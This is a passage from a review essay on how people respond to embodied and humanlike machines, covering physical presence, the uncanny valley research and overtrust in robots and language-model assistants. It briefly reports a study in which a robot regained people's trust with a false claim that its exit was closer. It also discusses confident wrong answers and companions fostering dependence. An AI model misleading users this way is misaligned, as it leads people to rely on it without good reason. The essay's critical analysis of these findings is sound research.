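All the characters so far were drawn on a screen, and a physical body might do more. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with robots on video or with animated characters. People found a robot in the same room more persuasive and viewed it more positively than one on a screen, and they performed better with it than with a robot on video. But they responded alike to a robot on video and an animated character. Li concluded that the robot's presence in the room matters more than its mechanical body.

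*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* reports an experiment in which people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on live video. They readily greeted and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to carry out an unusual request when the robot was physically there.

Li's survey recorded the direction of the results but did not combine their effect sizes. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues did so in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different* (2025), using studies that presented the same type of robot both in person and on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how humanlike the robot seemed, how strongly people felt they were with a social being, or how engaged people were. They suggest that researchers who can't afford a physical robot can reasonably use a virtual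 one.

The finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out that physical presence matters as much as a face does. Each of the three calculations used only 9 to 11 studies, whose results varied more than chance would explain. For engagement, the plausible range ran from a correlation of about −0.4 to 0.04, where zero means no difference. The 2.5% that Yee and colleagues found for faces is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16, and an effect of that size would fit within the range for all three outcomes.

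Esterwood and colleagues also did not analyse persuasion or task performance, where Li had found an advantage for physical robots. They do discuss an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, in which physical robots did better on objectively measured outcomes but no better on people's own ratings. Faces on a screen, by contrast, affected opinions more than behaviour. If both patterns are real, a robot's body and a drawn face affect people differently, and evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

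### One language model with different faces

Language models allow a cleaner experiment, in which a researcher presents the same answers from one model as text, as a voice, as an animated face or as a robot. The timing needs to stay the same too, because a character that pauses to gesture before answering also takes longer to answer.

The Georgia Tech studies are probably the best older guide to what such a test would find, because the hidden person behind the talking head could understand what people wanted better than most software of that period could. In the first study, people's opinions depended strongly on the task they were doing, but little on whether the face was animated, stiff or iconic. In the third, the kinds of errors the assistant made affected how useful people thought it was, while their feelings about it as a character were linked to how they saw its face and body. On this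 evidence, a more capable model should make an assistant more useful with or without a face, but it may not make people like a face they disliked before.

A small gain in liking matters more for an AI companion than for an assistant, because people use a companion largely for its company. An assistant that people enjoy but that doesn't help them work any better has arguably added little. Koda's conclusion that faces suit entertainment is also more relevant to a companion than to a spreadsheet.

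## The uncanny valley, from Mori's 1970 essay to later tests

Most of the experiments on faces compared a program with a face to one without, so they give little guidance on how realistic a face should be. Masahiro Mori, an engineering professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, had taken up that question in 1970. He proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, but only up to a point, after which liking drops. He called this drop the uncanny valley.

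### Mori's curve

*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorized English translation of Mori's 1970 essay, plots people's "affinity" for a thing against its human likeness. An industrial robot is near the bottom left of the graph because a mechanical arm inspires hardly any feeling. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up the first hill. Past the top of that hill, affinity falls sharply below zero, and it recovers only as the figure comes close to resembling a healthy person.

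Mori's main example of something in the valley was a realistic prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints. It seems real until someone shakes it and finds it limp and cold. He thought audiences could feel much more affinity for a Japanese bunraku puppet, which is less realistic up close, because they sit at a distance and its eyes and hands move like a person's.

He also claimed that movement makes the hills higher and the valley deeper. A factory robot becomes a little more appealing when its gripper moves like a hand, while a prosthetic hand becomes more disturbing when its fingers move. In another of his examples, the problem was the speed of the movement rather than movement itself. A robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka smiled using 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and the smile looked creepy when slowed to half speed.

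Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak and not risk the valley. His example was a wooden hand, made by a carver of Buddhist statues, that bends at the joints but keeps the colour of the wood.

The essay contains no measurements, and the curve is a sketch. "The uncanny valley was my intuition," Mori told Kageki (2012), in *An Uncanny Mind*. He had disliked wax figures since childhood, and the new electronic prosthetic hands gave him the same feeling. No robot of 1970 looked human. He meant the idea as advice to designers rather than a scientific statement, and by his account nobody responded to it until a robotics conference took it up in 2005. It then spread quickly. *No Place for Robots* puts the number of English-language articles and chapters mentioning it at over ten thousand in about a decade, and objects that people now treat it almost as a law of nature.

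Even what the vertical axis measures is uncertain. Mori coined the Japanese word for it, *shinwakan*, which translators first rendered as "familiarity". *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) points out that this translation makes no sense if familiarity is the opposite of novelty, because the bottom of the valley would then have to be more than 100% novel. Researchers have since measured liking, eeriness, familiarity and much else, which need not go together, since people can dislike a robot without finding it eerie.

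### Why a figure might seem eerie

Mori guessed that the feeling was part of a self-preservation instinct that protects people from corpses and other nearby dangers. Later researchers developed explanations that are easier to test.

One explanation for the uncanny valley is category confusion, the idea that a figure is unsettling because people can't readily decide whether it is human. If this is right, people should most dislike the faces they find hardest to classify.

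Another possible explanation is a mismatch between features, such as mechanical eyes in a human face or a human voice coming from a robot. In that case, a face halfway between robot and human need not be eerie, as long as all its features are about equally realistic. A variant of this explanation is that people's long experience of human faces makes them quick to notice anything odd, so huge eyes look fine on a cartoon but disturbing on a realistic face.

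Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, argued that a humanlike face is unnerving less because of how it looks than because it suggests that the machine can feel. They argued that people are happy for machines to do things but not to feel things. If they are right, a machine with no face should also be unnerving when people believe that it has feelings.

In a first experiment, about 120 people recruited at subway stations and campus dining halls watched a 12-second video of a lifelike robot called Kaspar. Some saw its face, while others saw it from behind, where only wiring and electrical parts were visible. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the face rated their unease at 1.77 on average, compared with 1.32 for those who saw the wiring. People who saw the face also thought Kaspar slightly more able to feel pain and fear, but no more able to plan.

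Gray and Wegner then ran a test without a face. They gave 45 people a written description of a supercomputer and asked how uneasy it made them. Unease averaged 1.22 when the text described it as a normal computer but much more powerful, 1.36 when the text gave it self-control and the ability to plan, and 3.27 when the text gave it hunger, fear and other emotions. A last experiment tested the reverse, a person missing a mental ability. Unease averaged 2.88 for a man described as unable to feel, 1.98 for one unable to plan, and 1.88 for a normal man.

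A paragraph of text therefore unsettled people more than Kaspar's face did, although the two figures come from different people in different experiments. The text told them that the computer had feelings, and most of them accepted this for the questionnaire. Someone using a real product has to decide whether to believe that it has feelings. Gray and Wegner also concede that other things can cause eeriness, since researchers have found an uncanny valley in monkeys, which probably don't think about whether a robot has feelings.

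### Tests of the curve

Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, went through 550 publications and found 17 articles that tested one of these ideas well enough to count. They tallied how many studies supported each prediction:

| Prediction | Studies in support |
|---|---|
| People like almost-human figures least, whichever way the researcher varies human likeness | 1 of 8 |
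| Apart from any valley, people like figures more as they become more humanlike | 7 of 9 |
| People dislike figures on the border between "artificial" and "human" | 0 of 2 |
| People dislike figures whose features differ in realism | 4 of 4 |
| Odd features are worse on humanlike figures than on artificial ones | 3 of 4 |

The only study that supported Mori's simple curve used pictures of prosthetic hands, which were his own example. Mismatch did best, with support from all four studies that tested it, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. One was Gray and Wegner's study, in which the supercomputer had no visible features to mismatch. Another, on faces and voices, used a single pair of characters. Counting studies also gives a tiny effect the same weight as a huge one.

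Mori's claim about movement remained untested, because no study met the reviewers' standards. In two studies, movement changed how people felt, but only about a sick-looking character in one and a zombie in the other, and the effects went in opposite directions. The limited evidence suggested simply that people prefer more humanlike movement.

Maya Mathur and David Reichling thought earlier researchers had used unsuitable sets of images. Some had compared only a few robots, and others had blended a robot's face into a person's by computer, which can produce ghostly double features that would look unpleasant on any face. For their 2016 paper in *Cognition*, Mathur and Reichling instead collected photographs of 80 real robot faces, from plainly mechanical to nearly indistinguishable from a person. Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over “Uncanny Valley”* reports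 that people's liking rose, fell and rose again as the faces became more humanlike, much as Mori had drawn it. Liking followed the same pattern for six edited faces that differed only in how mechanical they looked.

They also tested whether people would trust the robots. For each face, participants received imaginary money and chose how much to send to the robot. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the robot would then decide how much to return. Someone who sent 30 of 100 units, for example, kept 70 and depended on the robot to return some of its 90. Participants believed that playing well would earn them a real bonus. They sent less money to robots in the valley, but the dip was smaller than the dip in liking and depended partly on the robot's expression. An eerie face therefore seems to reduce trust less than liking, at least when people first see the robot in a photograph.

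In the paper's highlights, which Bownds (2015) reprints, Mathur and Reichling say that category confusion may occur in the valley but did not account for it. A larger experiment made this much clearer. In *Uncanny but not confusing* (Mathur, Reichling and colleagues, 2020), 358 people in four countries rated 182 faces, 122 of robots and 60 of humans, on a scale from −100 for extremely mechanical to +100 for extremely humanlike. They rated how likable each face was on a similar scale. The curve that best fitted their answers had these turning points:

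| Point on the curve | Human likeness | Likability |
|---|---|---|
| First peak | −80.9 | −18.0 |
| Bottom of the valley | −23.6 | −67.4 |
| Second peak | 93.2 | 59.6 |

Participants also had to click quickly on "robot" or "human" for each face. They were evenly split at a human likeness of 42.5, far from the bottom of the valley. They almost always classed the most disliked faces as robots, and on average they did not dislike the most ambiguous ones. The software tracked the mouse as they chose, because someone torn between two answers tends to swerve on the way to a button. The main measures of this swerving accounted for at most about 8% of the effect of human likeness on liking, and possibly none.

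This is strong but not conclusive evidence against category confusion. *Understanding the Uncanny* (2017), in which 72 people reacted to pictures of 60 robots and humans, concluded that ambiguous figures and figures with atypical features both provoke aversion. A robot that is hard to classify often mixes human and mechanical features, so mismatch may explain some of that result.

The position of the valley may also explain why Kätsyri and colleagues found so little support for Mori's curve. The valley is at a human likeness of −23.6, only 38% of the way from mechanical to human, and Mathur and colleagues note that many earlier experiments used only faces from the very humanlike end. Researchers who test only faces to the right of the valley will see liking rise steadily with human likeness and conclude that the valley doesn't exist.

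Their curve raises a problem for Mori's advice, though, because people mildly disliked the robots even at the first peak. Mathur and colleagues warn that a deliberately mechanical design might severely limit a robot's social success. But they chose photographs with neutral expressions to keep emotion from distorting the results. People would probably like a toy robot that smiles and moves in their living room more than they would have liked its photograph in that experiment.

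Diel and colleagues combined 247 results from 72 studies and found a large effect (Hedges' g = 1.01), with average ratings of ordinary and uncanny figures about one standard deviation apart. A random rating of an ordinary figure would be more favourable than a random rating of an uncanny one about 76% of the time, while the equivalent figure for having a face rather than none is 59%. Choosing the wrong face may therefore do considerably more harm than adding a face does good, although this comparison may overstate the harm because uncanny valley researchers pick or build figures they expect to be eerie.

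The meta-analysis gives weaker evidence about the cause. Distorting a face produced the largest average effect, 1.46, which fits the idea that people are sensitive to odd features. Blending one image into another, the usual way to test category confusion, produced 0.94. But the plausible range for distortion ran from 0.69 to 2.24, so the two methods may not differ. In another meta-analysis, Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) described earlier findings on the uncanny valley as inconclusive. Overall, the evidence favours mismatched or odd features over category confusion as the cause, and suggests that the valley appears with only some kinds of humanlike design.

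### Whether eeriness sank the products

The Office paper clip and the home robots Jibo, Kuri and Cozmo were cartoonlike by design, which is roughly what Mori recommended, yet all of them disappeared from the market. None of the main products sold since 1995 had a realistic human face, so the uncanny valley as Mori described it is very unlikely to explain their failure.

Pepper is a less clear case because it was humanoid, and if the valley lies closer to the mechanical end than Mori thought, a robot could fall into it without looking nearly human. Sales records also don't count people who saw one of these robots in an advert, found it creepy and dismissed it. But Anki's robots reportedly sold well, which would be strange if their appearance repelled people.

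Eeriness is a better explanation for the reception of androids, robots built to look like people. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, people who met robots in person several times liked the android Geminoid HI-2 less than the machinelike Robovie R2. Friendly behaviour made a robot more likable, but how much it helped depended on the robot's body. *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley* quotes a YouTube user's comment on a Japanese android: "This thing is what nightmares get nightmares from." In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (2025), people rated androids as less likable, less friendly and less relaxing than both ordinary robots and real faces, which lie on either side of the uncanny valley.

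Computer-animated people are the other good fit for the theory, because they have the kind of face it is about. Atlas of Science mentions the eerie characters in the film *The Polar Express*, and Kätsyri and colleagues note that journalists have blamed the uncanny valley for the poor sales of some animated films. That explanation for the sales remains a guess.

Companies may have avoided such faces partly because Mori's warning was so well known. If so, the uncanny valley is missing from the list of product failures because designers avoided it, and a company that gives an AI companion a photorealistic face could still run into it. A partly humanlike face may be worse than no face. Elizabeth Broadbent and colleagues showed people a robot whose screen displayed a humanlike face, a silver face or no face. PsyPost's *When it comes to robots, people prefer no face to an eerie face* reports that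 people liked the humanlike face best and the silver one least. Participants said that the silver face seemed to lack emotion and was human enough to be creepy. Broadbent's main caveat was that the study tested only three versions.

### Eeriness in conversation

A cartoonlike device can still make people uneasy because it records them or because of how it talks. In the study of faces and voices that Kätsyri and colleagues reviewed, a robot with a human voice and a human with a synthetic voice both seemed eerier than the same characters with matching voices. This suggests that a more natural voice could make a mechanical-looking companion more unsettling. But one pair of characters is weak evidence, and people have since had years to get used to human-sounding voices from plastic speakers.

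Whether a machine seems to have feelings probably matters more for companions. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (2024) found that people's generosity towards a machine depends on whether they think it can feel, while their trust depends on whether they think it can plan and act. People may therefore treat a companion more kindly if it seems to have feelings, which gives its maker a reason to design it that way, but by Gray and Wegner's account this also risks making it eerie.

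*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from robots that run on language models, although its aim was to find out whether such a robot could judge how a conversation had gone for the person. The study used transcripts of conversations between a Furhat robot running on GPT-3.5 and 25 older adults in Sweden, who each talked with it for about seven minutes and then rated the experience. Five language models read the transcripts, played the robot's role and estimated those ratings.

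The models estimated people's enjoyment fairly well. Their estimates correlated with people's own answers at 0.46 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. A simple program that scores the emotional tone of words reached 0.67, so estimating enjoyment may not take much understanding. The models did worse than guessing when they estimated whether people had found the conversation comfortable or strange. Those correlations ran from −0.44 to −0.67, meaning the models tended to give the highest comfort scores to the people who had found the conversation strangest.

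The likely reason is that people rarely say they feel strange. Those who hinted at it sounded curious, and the models misclassified curiosity as comfort. Seven of the 25 reported that the conversation was both very enjoyable and very strange, and the models rated all seven as comfortable.

Lockwood and colleagues then had four members of their laboratory talk to Nao, a small humanoid robot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both sides gave ratings after each turn. One person began by asking how Nao perceived the world and went on to discuss consciousness and souls. Over four turns, that person's rating of strangeness rose from 2 to the maximum of 5, while the robot's estimate stayed at 2. Another, who discussed whether software is like a soul that can exist without a body, also ended at 5. A third, who talked about fears and a difficult day, rated the strangeness at only 2.

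Nao's body was the same throughout, so its appearance can't account for these differences. They fit Gray and Wegner's idea that an apparent mind can be unsettling by itself, though four colleagues are a very small sample, and a discussion of souls might feel odd with anyone. The four rated their enjoyment at 4.5 out of 5 on average, which suggests that strangeness doesn't necessarily drive people away. A company that wants to know whether its companion unsettles people will have to ask them, because a language model used to detect discomfort in the conversation may well classify them as enjoying themselves.

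## Trusting humanlike machines too much or too little, from 2004

People can find a robot unsettling and still believe what it tells them. In two experiments for the thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing misleading details, supposedly from a robot that looked human, mechanical or something in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the details misled people. When an assistant gives advice, whether people follow the good advice and ignore the bad matters more than whether they like its face.

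### Trust calibration

Much of the research on trusting machines concerned autopilots and factory controls, which have no face. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) combined this work with research on trust between people. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and reliance as what the person then does.

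People can keep relying on a machine after they come to trust it less. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) describes an online experiment in which people could earn up to $1 extra for getting out of a maze quickly. After a robot had guided them badly, people tended to say they trusted it less, but many used it again in a second maze because they thought it was better than no guidance.

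Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See give examples of people trusting machines too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

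Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. One user accepts them all. Another gives up on the assistant when its third recommendation turns out to be wrong. A third can partly tell good advice from bad, and accepts 90% of the right recommendations but 25% of the wrong ones. A fourth knows that the assistant is right 80% of the time, and so accepts 80% of its recommendations, but picks them at random.

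| User | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Gives up after an early error | 2 | 1 | 78 | 19 | 21 |
| Can partly tell right from wrong | 72 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 87 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |

The random user relies on the assistant exactly as often as it is right, but would have done better by accepting everything, so trust that is calibrated only on average is not enough. Lee and See also want trust to be specific, so that it differs between a machine's functions and changes when the situation affects how well the machine works.

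The table treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that accepting a right recommendation gains 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses c points, and rejecting a recommendation changes nothing. The totals are then:

Accepting everything: 80 − 20c

Giving up after an early error: 2 − c

Partly telling right from wrong: 72 − 5c

If c is 1, these come to 60, 1 and 67. If c is 10, as it might be for advice about medicines, they come to −120, −8 and 22. The user who gave up early looked unwise in the table but does far better than the trusting user when mistakes are serious. These two users score the same when c is about 4.1. Whether someone trusts an assistant too little therefore depends on how serious its mistakes are as well as how often it is right.

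According to Lee and See, people base trust on a machine's past performance, on how it works, or on what they think its purpose is. Trust based on an understanding of someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on their reliability alone. An AI companion's caring tone suggests good intentions but is no evidence of accuracy, so the companion might gain this more durable trust without giving better advice.

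### Following a robot that has just failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire for the best-known experiment on overtrust, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. Volunteers, mostly college students, followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which first led some of them into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

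While each volunteer read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot lit up, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. It was pointing away from the way they had come in, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly. The researchers had expected those people to ignore it. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) also describes further attempts to discredit the robot, including several trials in which it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Wagner, who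 worked on the experiment, counts 29 people who had seen the robot fail in some way, and says 27 of them followed it or stood by it. In a real fire, standing by the robot could be as dangerous as following it.

A home robot persuaded people to do odd things even when there was no emergency. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, had 40 people visit a house, supposedly for lunch with a friend, who was out when a robot received them. The robot worked properly for some visitors, but for others it carried out their selections incorrectly and sometimes drove the wrong way. It then asked both groups to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, for which it gave them the password.

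Visitors who had seen the faults rated the robot as less trustworthy but were about as willing as the others to do what it asked. Of the 40, 27 poured the juice. Compliance depended on the request, for example on whether its effects could be undone, so people apparently used some judgement about what they were doing.

In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues analysed the visitors' explanations. Twenty-six visitors said they had just followed instructions, and six expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were taking part in an experiment, but more may have acted for that reason, since nobody asked about this directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher.

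Staged emergencies are hard to interpret mainly because ethics boards don't let researchers put people in real danger, and participants can guess as much. Some of the volunteers in the smoke said they had not felt in immediate danger, and several attributed the risk to the experiment. Someone who trusts a university to keep them safe may follow a robot they don't trust. Many volunteers had also concentrated on the robot and never noticed the exit sign, so Wagner doubts that they considered whether to trust the robot. When asked, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but he thinks they inferred this afterwards from what they had done.

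The staged fire is good evidence of what people do when an alarm sounds and one conspicuous object points the way, but not of how far they would rely on a robot at home after a month. It also can't show that a humanlike design was responsible, because nobody tested whether an illuminated arrow would have worked as well. The home robot study can't show this either, because it didn't compare the robot with a less humanlike device.

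Salem and colleagues thought it would be revealing to study people who didn't know they were in an experiment, but expected ethics boards to refuse. Serena Booth, a student, came close by sending a robot to ask people to let it into a locked dormitory. Robohub's *In automation we trust* reports that people on their own let it in 19% of the time and groups 71%. Wagner says that when Booth disguised it as a food delivery robot, people on their own let it in about 80% of the time. Of the 15 people who thought it might be a bomb threat, 13 let it in. The robot had the same abilities with or without the disguise, so a believable purpose seems to explain most of the difference.

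### Losing trust after one mistake

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), people used their own computers to follow a virtual robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. A message then announced a fire and said that they would not survive unless they got out quickly, and a timer gave them 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another about as far away. Of the people the robot had led straight to the meeting room, 71% went to the exit it pointed to, compared with 24% of those it had taken on a detour.

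The two experiments had similar scenarios but gave opposite results. Wagner suggests this may be because people under stress concentrate on the most obvious way out and forget what they know about the robot. People at their own computers may also have felt less pressure to go along with an experimenter's robot. The simulation is the better guide to everyday use in that respect, because someone asking a home assistant for advice is usually calm and has other options. It suggests that people readily abandon a machine after seeing it make a mistake.

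The simulation mainly tested how a robot could regain people's trust. After the detour, the robot sometimes displayed an apology or a promise to do better, either on reaching the meeting room or later, when it asked people to follow it out during the fire. In another version, it claimed during the fire that "This exit is closer." All the messages given during the fire raised the number of people who followed the robot to about the level for a robot that had made no mistake, but those shown at the meeting room had no significant effect.

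The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the two apologies could have been due to chance. The researchers also left out people who could not say afterwards what message the robot had given. This may exaggerate how well the messages worked, because people who pay attention to a robot are probably more likely to follow it.

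Robinette and colleagues call this trust repair, but it restored people's willingness to follow the robot without making the robot a better guide. Its exit was not really closer, and nobody tried to check whether it was. A well-timed sentence made people rely on the robot again without giving them a good reason to, which is worrying for machines whose main skill is producing sentences.

Trust can also be low before a machine makes any mistake. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a study in which SoftBank's humanoid robot Pepper tried to persuade people either as a peer or as an authority. It persuaded about 60% of people as a peer, but only about 25% of the men and 45% of the women as an authority. This complicates Georgia Tech's suggestion that people in the smoke followed the guide robot because it had become an "authority figure", since a robot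 apparently can't gain authority just by acting as if it has it. But the low rates show too little trust only if the robot's suggestions were good.

### How much a humanlike design adds

Apart from the two with the witness statement, the experiments described so far changed how well a robot worked, what it said or what it seemed to be for, rather than how human it seemed. In *The Mind in the Machine*, by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, people in a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more if it had a name, a gender and a voice. The next question is whether such trust survives mistakes.

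*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the adviser was more humanlike, especially when people were less certain. When the advisers also tried to repair trust as a person would, the differences between them largely disappeared.

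De Visser and colleagues call this "trust resilience". It helps when a good adviser makes a single mistake, because the user won't give up on it too early. But in these experiments the advice kept getting worse, so people who went on trusting it were becoming less well calibrated. A humanlike quality can therefore keep people from trusting a machine too little, but it can also lead them to trust it too much.

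The effect may not be robust. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* reports a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. After each guess, they saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, then gave a final answer. The accuracy of the recommendations fell in stages from 100% to 0%. Trust declined differently across advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. This result weakens the original finding but doesn't refute it, because guessing first may have helped people notice bad advice, and learning vocabulary is a different task from the original one.

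Broader evidence suggests that trust depends more on a robot's performance than on its appearance. *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which found that a robot's performance influences trust most. The doctoral thesis *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, which used videos of machines, likewise concludes that people may base their trust more on performance than on humanlike looks or behaviour. A 2021 meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues found that humanlike design improved people's responses to robots overall, but not how well people and robots performed tasks together.

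A company therefore can't expect a face to make up for an assistant's obviously poor performance. People may still trust an assistant too much if its mistakes are hard to see, because they can base their trust on performance only if they can judge it.

### Fluent speech

People responded to how a program phrased its advice well before language models existed. Lee and See describe research by Nass and a colleague in which dominant people tended to like computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Users can't judge from either phrase whether the advice is right. A language model can use either style with anyone, and it can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

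A companion that claims to be lonely may make its user kinder to it without making them trust its advice more, if the 2024 finding that apparent feelings affect generosity rather than trust also holds for language models. The companion could still do harm by encouraging emotional dependence.

In the broadest recent survey, *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use large language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They conclude that these models often make overtrust worse. Personalization, good manners and humanlike behaviour make people more willing to trust a robot, and apparent confidence can hide its uncertainty. They also describe how people can come to trust a robot too little. Fluent speech can lead people to expect more from a robot than its clumsy movements can deliver, and they may lose trust abruptly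 when the model makes something up. How to win that trust back remains an open question, and an apology that is too long or irrelevant can disrupt the conversation.

The review is better evidence that researchers have encountered these problems than of how common they are. Wang and colleagues did not calculate an average effect, and the studies used very different methods. Most studies observed people only briefly, so they can't show how trust changes once the novelty wears off. In some, a researcher approved or corrected the model's replies before the robot spoke, which would remove many of the mistakes that people at home would have to notice themselves. The review also left out chatbots without a robot body, the kind most people use.

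People already trusted robots too much in 2015 and 2016, when they followed robots that couldn't hold a conversation. Fluent speech has probably made mistakes harder to notice. Anyone can see that a robot has gone into the wrong room, and in the simulation most people then stopped following it, but a false statement in a well-written answer looks much like a true one. A language model can also apologize or give a reason whenever the user hesitates, which is when the simulated robot's messages worked.

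Language models have also become more reliable, so relying on them more is partly justified. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example is now right 95 times out of 100, and the discerning user is no better at spotting errors than before. This user accepts 85.5 right recommendations and 1.25 wrong ones on average, for a total of 85.5 − 1.25c, while accepting everything gives 95 − 5c. The discerning user now does better only if c is above about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for the less reliable assistant. For everyday questions, accepting everything may now be sensible, but people who get used to it may keep doing it when the stakes are high.

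Fluent speech has therefore probably shifted the usual error towards trusting machines too much when they give advice, though the evidence is mostly indirect. The shift is less clear for robots that do physical tasks, because people can see a robot fail even if the model's output overstates the robot's abilities. Trust is harder to judge with companions than in either case, because someone who asks one whether to leave a partner, or whether a friend is being unkind, may never find out if the answer was wrong, and so has little chance to learn how far to trust the next one.

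## How people lived with robots and voice assistants, from 2005

People who met a robot briefly in a laboratory or classroom usually liked it. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which children aged four to six learned about as much from a robot over two sessions as from an adult or a tablet, but strongly preferred the robot. Results like this encouraged the hope that people would keep coming back to a machine they found appealing. Lester and colleagues had already hoped for this with their cartoon insect.

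Earlier research on why people accept new technology couldn't test that hope. *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2018) points out that this research mostly explained why people start using a product. From the mid-2000s, a few researchers left robots in people's homes for months to see what happened next. Some people stopped using them, and people's reasons for continuing differed from their reasons for starting.

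### How to detect a novelty effect

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to see whether early enthusiasm fades, because total use can hide what each person does. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12 days of orders at a talking coffee robot in a university building. Customers placed 148 orders, with a median of 11 a day. The researchers used video to find that these orders came from 108 people, 93 of whom ordered only once.

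Other conditions also have to stay the same. RoboCafé had a chatty mode, in which the robot made small talk, and a task mode, in which it kept to the order. The median was 13.5 orders on chatty days and 8 on task days. But the researchers discarded three days because of setup mistakes, which left all the chatty days in the first two weeks and only task days in the third. Orders may have fallen because the robot stopped chatting or because people had got used to the robot. Separating these explanations would have required using both modes every week.

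A robot can seem to become more popular when people who dislike it drop out of a study. Suppose ten households rate a robot out of ten, and five give it 8 while five give it 4, so the average is 6. If the five unhappy households stop using it and leave the study, the average rises to 8, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers therefore have to report who left, and ideally ask them why.

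Sung, Christensen and Grinter, in *Robots in the Wild*, gave Roomba robot vacuum cleaners to 30 households and made 149 home visits over six months, about five per household. Repeated visits let researchers compare each household with its own earlier behaviour. They may also increase the use they are meant to measure, because a family expecting a researcher has a reason to get the robot out beforehand. Asking people to make a real decision avoids some of this effect. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, participants lived with a robot called Hyodol for four months and then decided whether to keep it or return it.

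The studies of social robots in this section had no comparison group using a plain device, so they can show that people lost interest in a robot, but not whether a plain device would have kept their interest longer.

### The expectation gap as a formula

A novelty can wear off even when a product does everything its owner expected. An expectation gap is a different problem, and Komatsu and Yamada (2011), in *Adaptation gap hypothesis*, gave it a formula. They call it the adaptation gap, AG, and define it as the ability a person perceives after using a machine minus the ability they expected beforehand:

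AG = F(after) − F(before)

Suppose one person buys a humanlike robot and expects its ability to be 8 out of 10, while another buys a plain robot and expects 3. Both find that their robot's ability is 5.

Humanlike robot: AG = 5 − 8 = −3

Plain robot: AG = 5 − 3 = +2

The robots are equally capable, but Komatsu and Yamada predict that the first owner will be disappointed and stop using the robot, while the second will keep using it. When the gap is zero, they expect people to see the machine as just an instrument. If they are right, a company can fix the humanlike robot either by making it three points more capable or by making it look less capable, which is usually much cheaper. They cite earlier researchers who recommended using as few humanlike features as possible so that people wouldn't misjudge a robot's abilities.

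To test the idea, Komatsu and Yamada had 20 Japanese students play a video game in which they guessed which of three hills contained a coin. A robot beside each player suggested a hill. Half the students had Sony's robot dog Aibo, which barked its suggestions, and half had a Lego robot, which beeped its suggestions. An experimenter in the next room controlled both robots and made their suggestions correct 60% of the time. The students rated the robot's abilities and their impression of it before and after the game, which took about ten minutes.

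Nine students found the robot more capable than they had expected, and their impression of it improved by about 4.9 points on a scale with a maximum of 63. Ten found it less capable, and their impression worsened by about 3.4 points. The researchers left out the last student, who found the robot as capable as expected.

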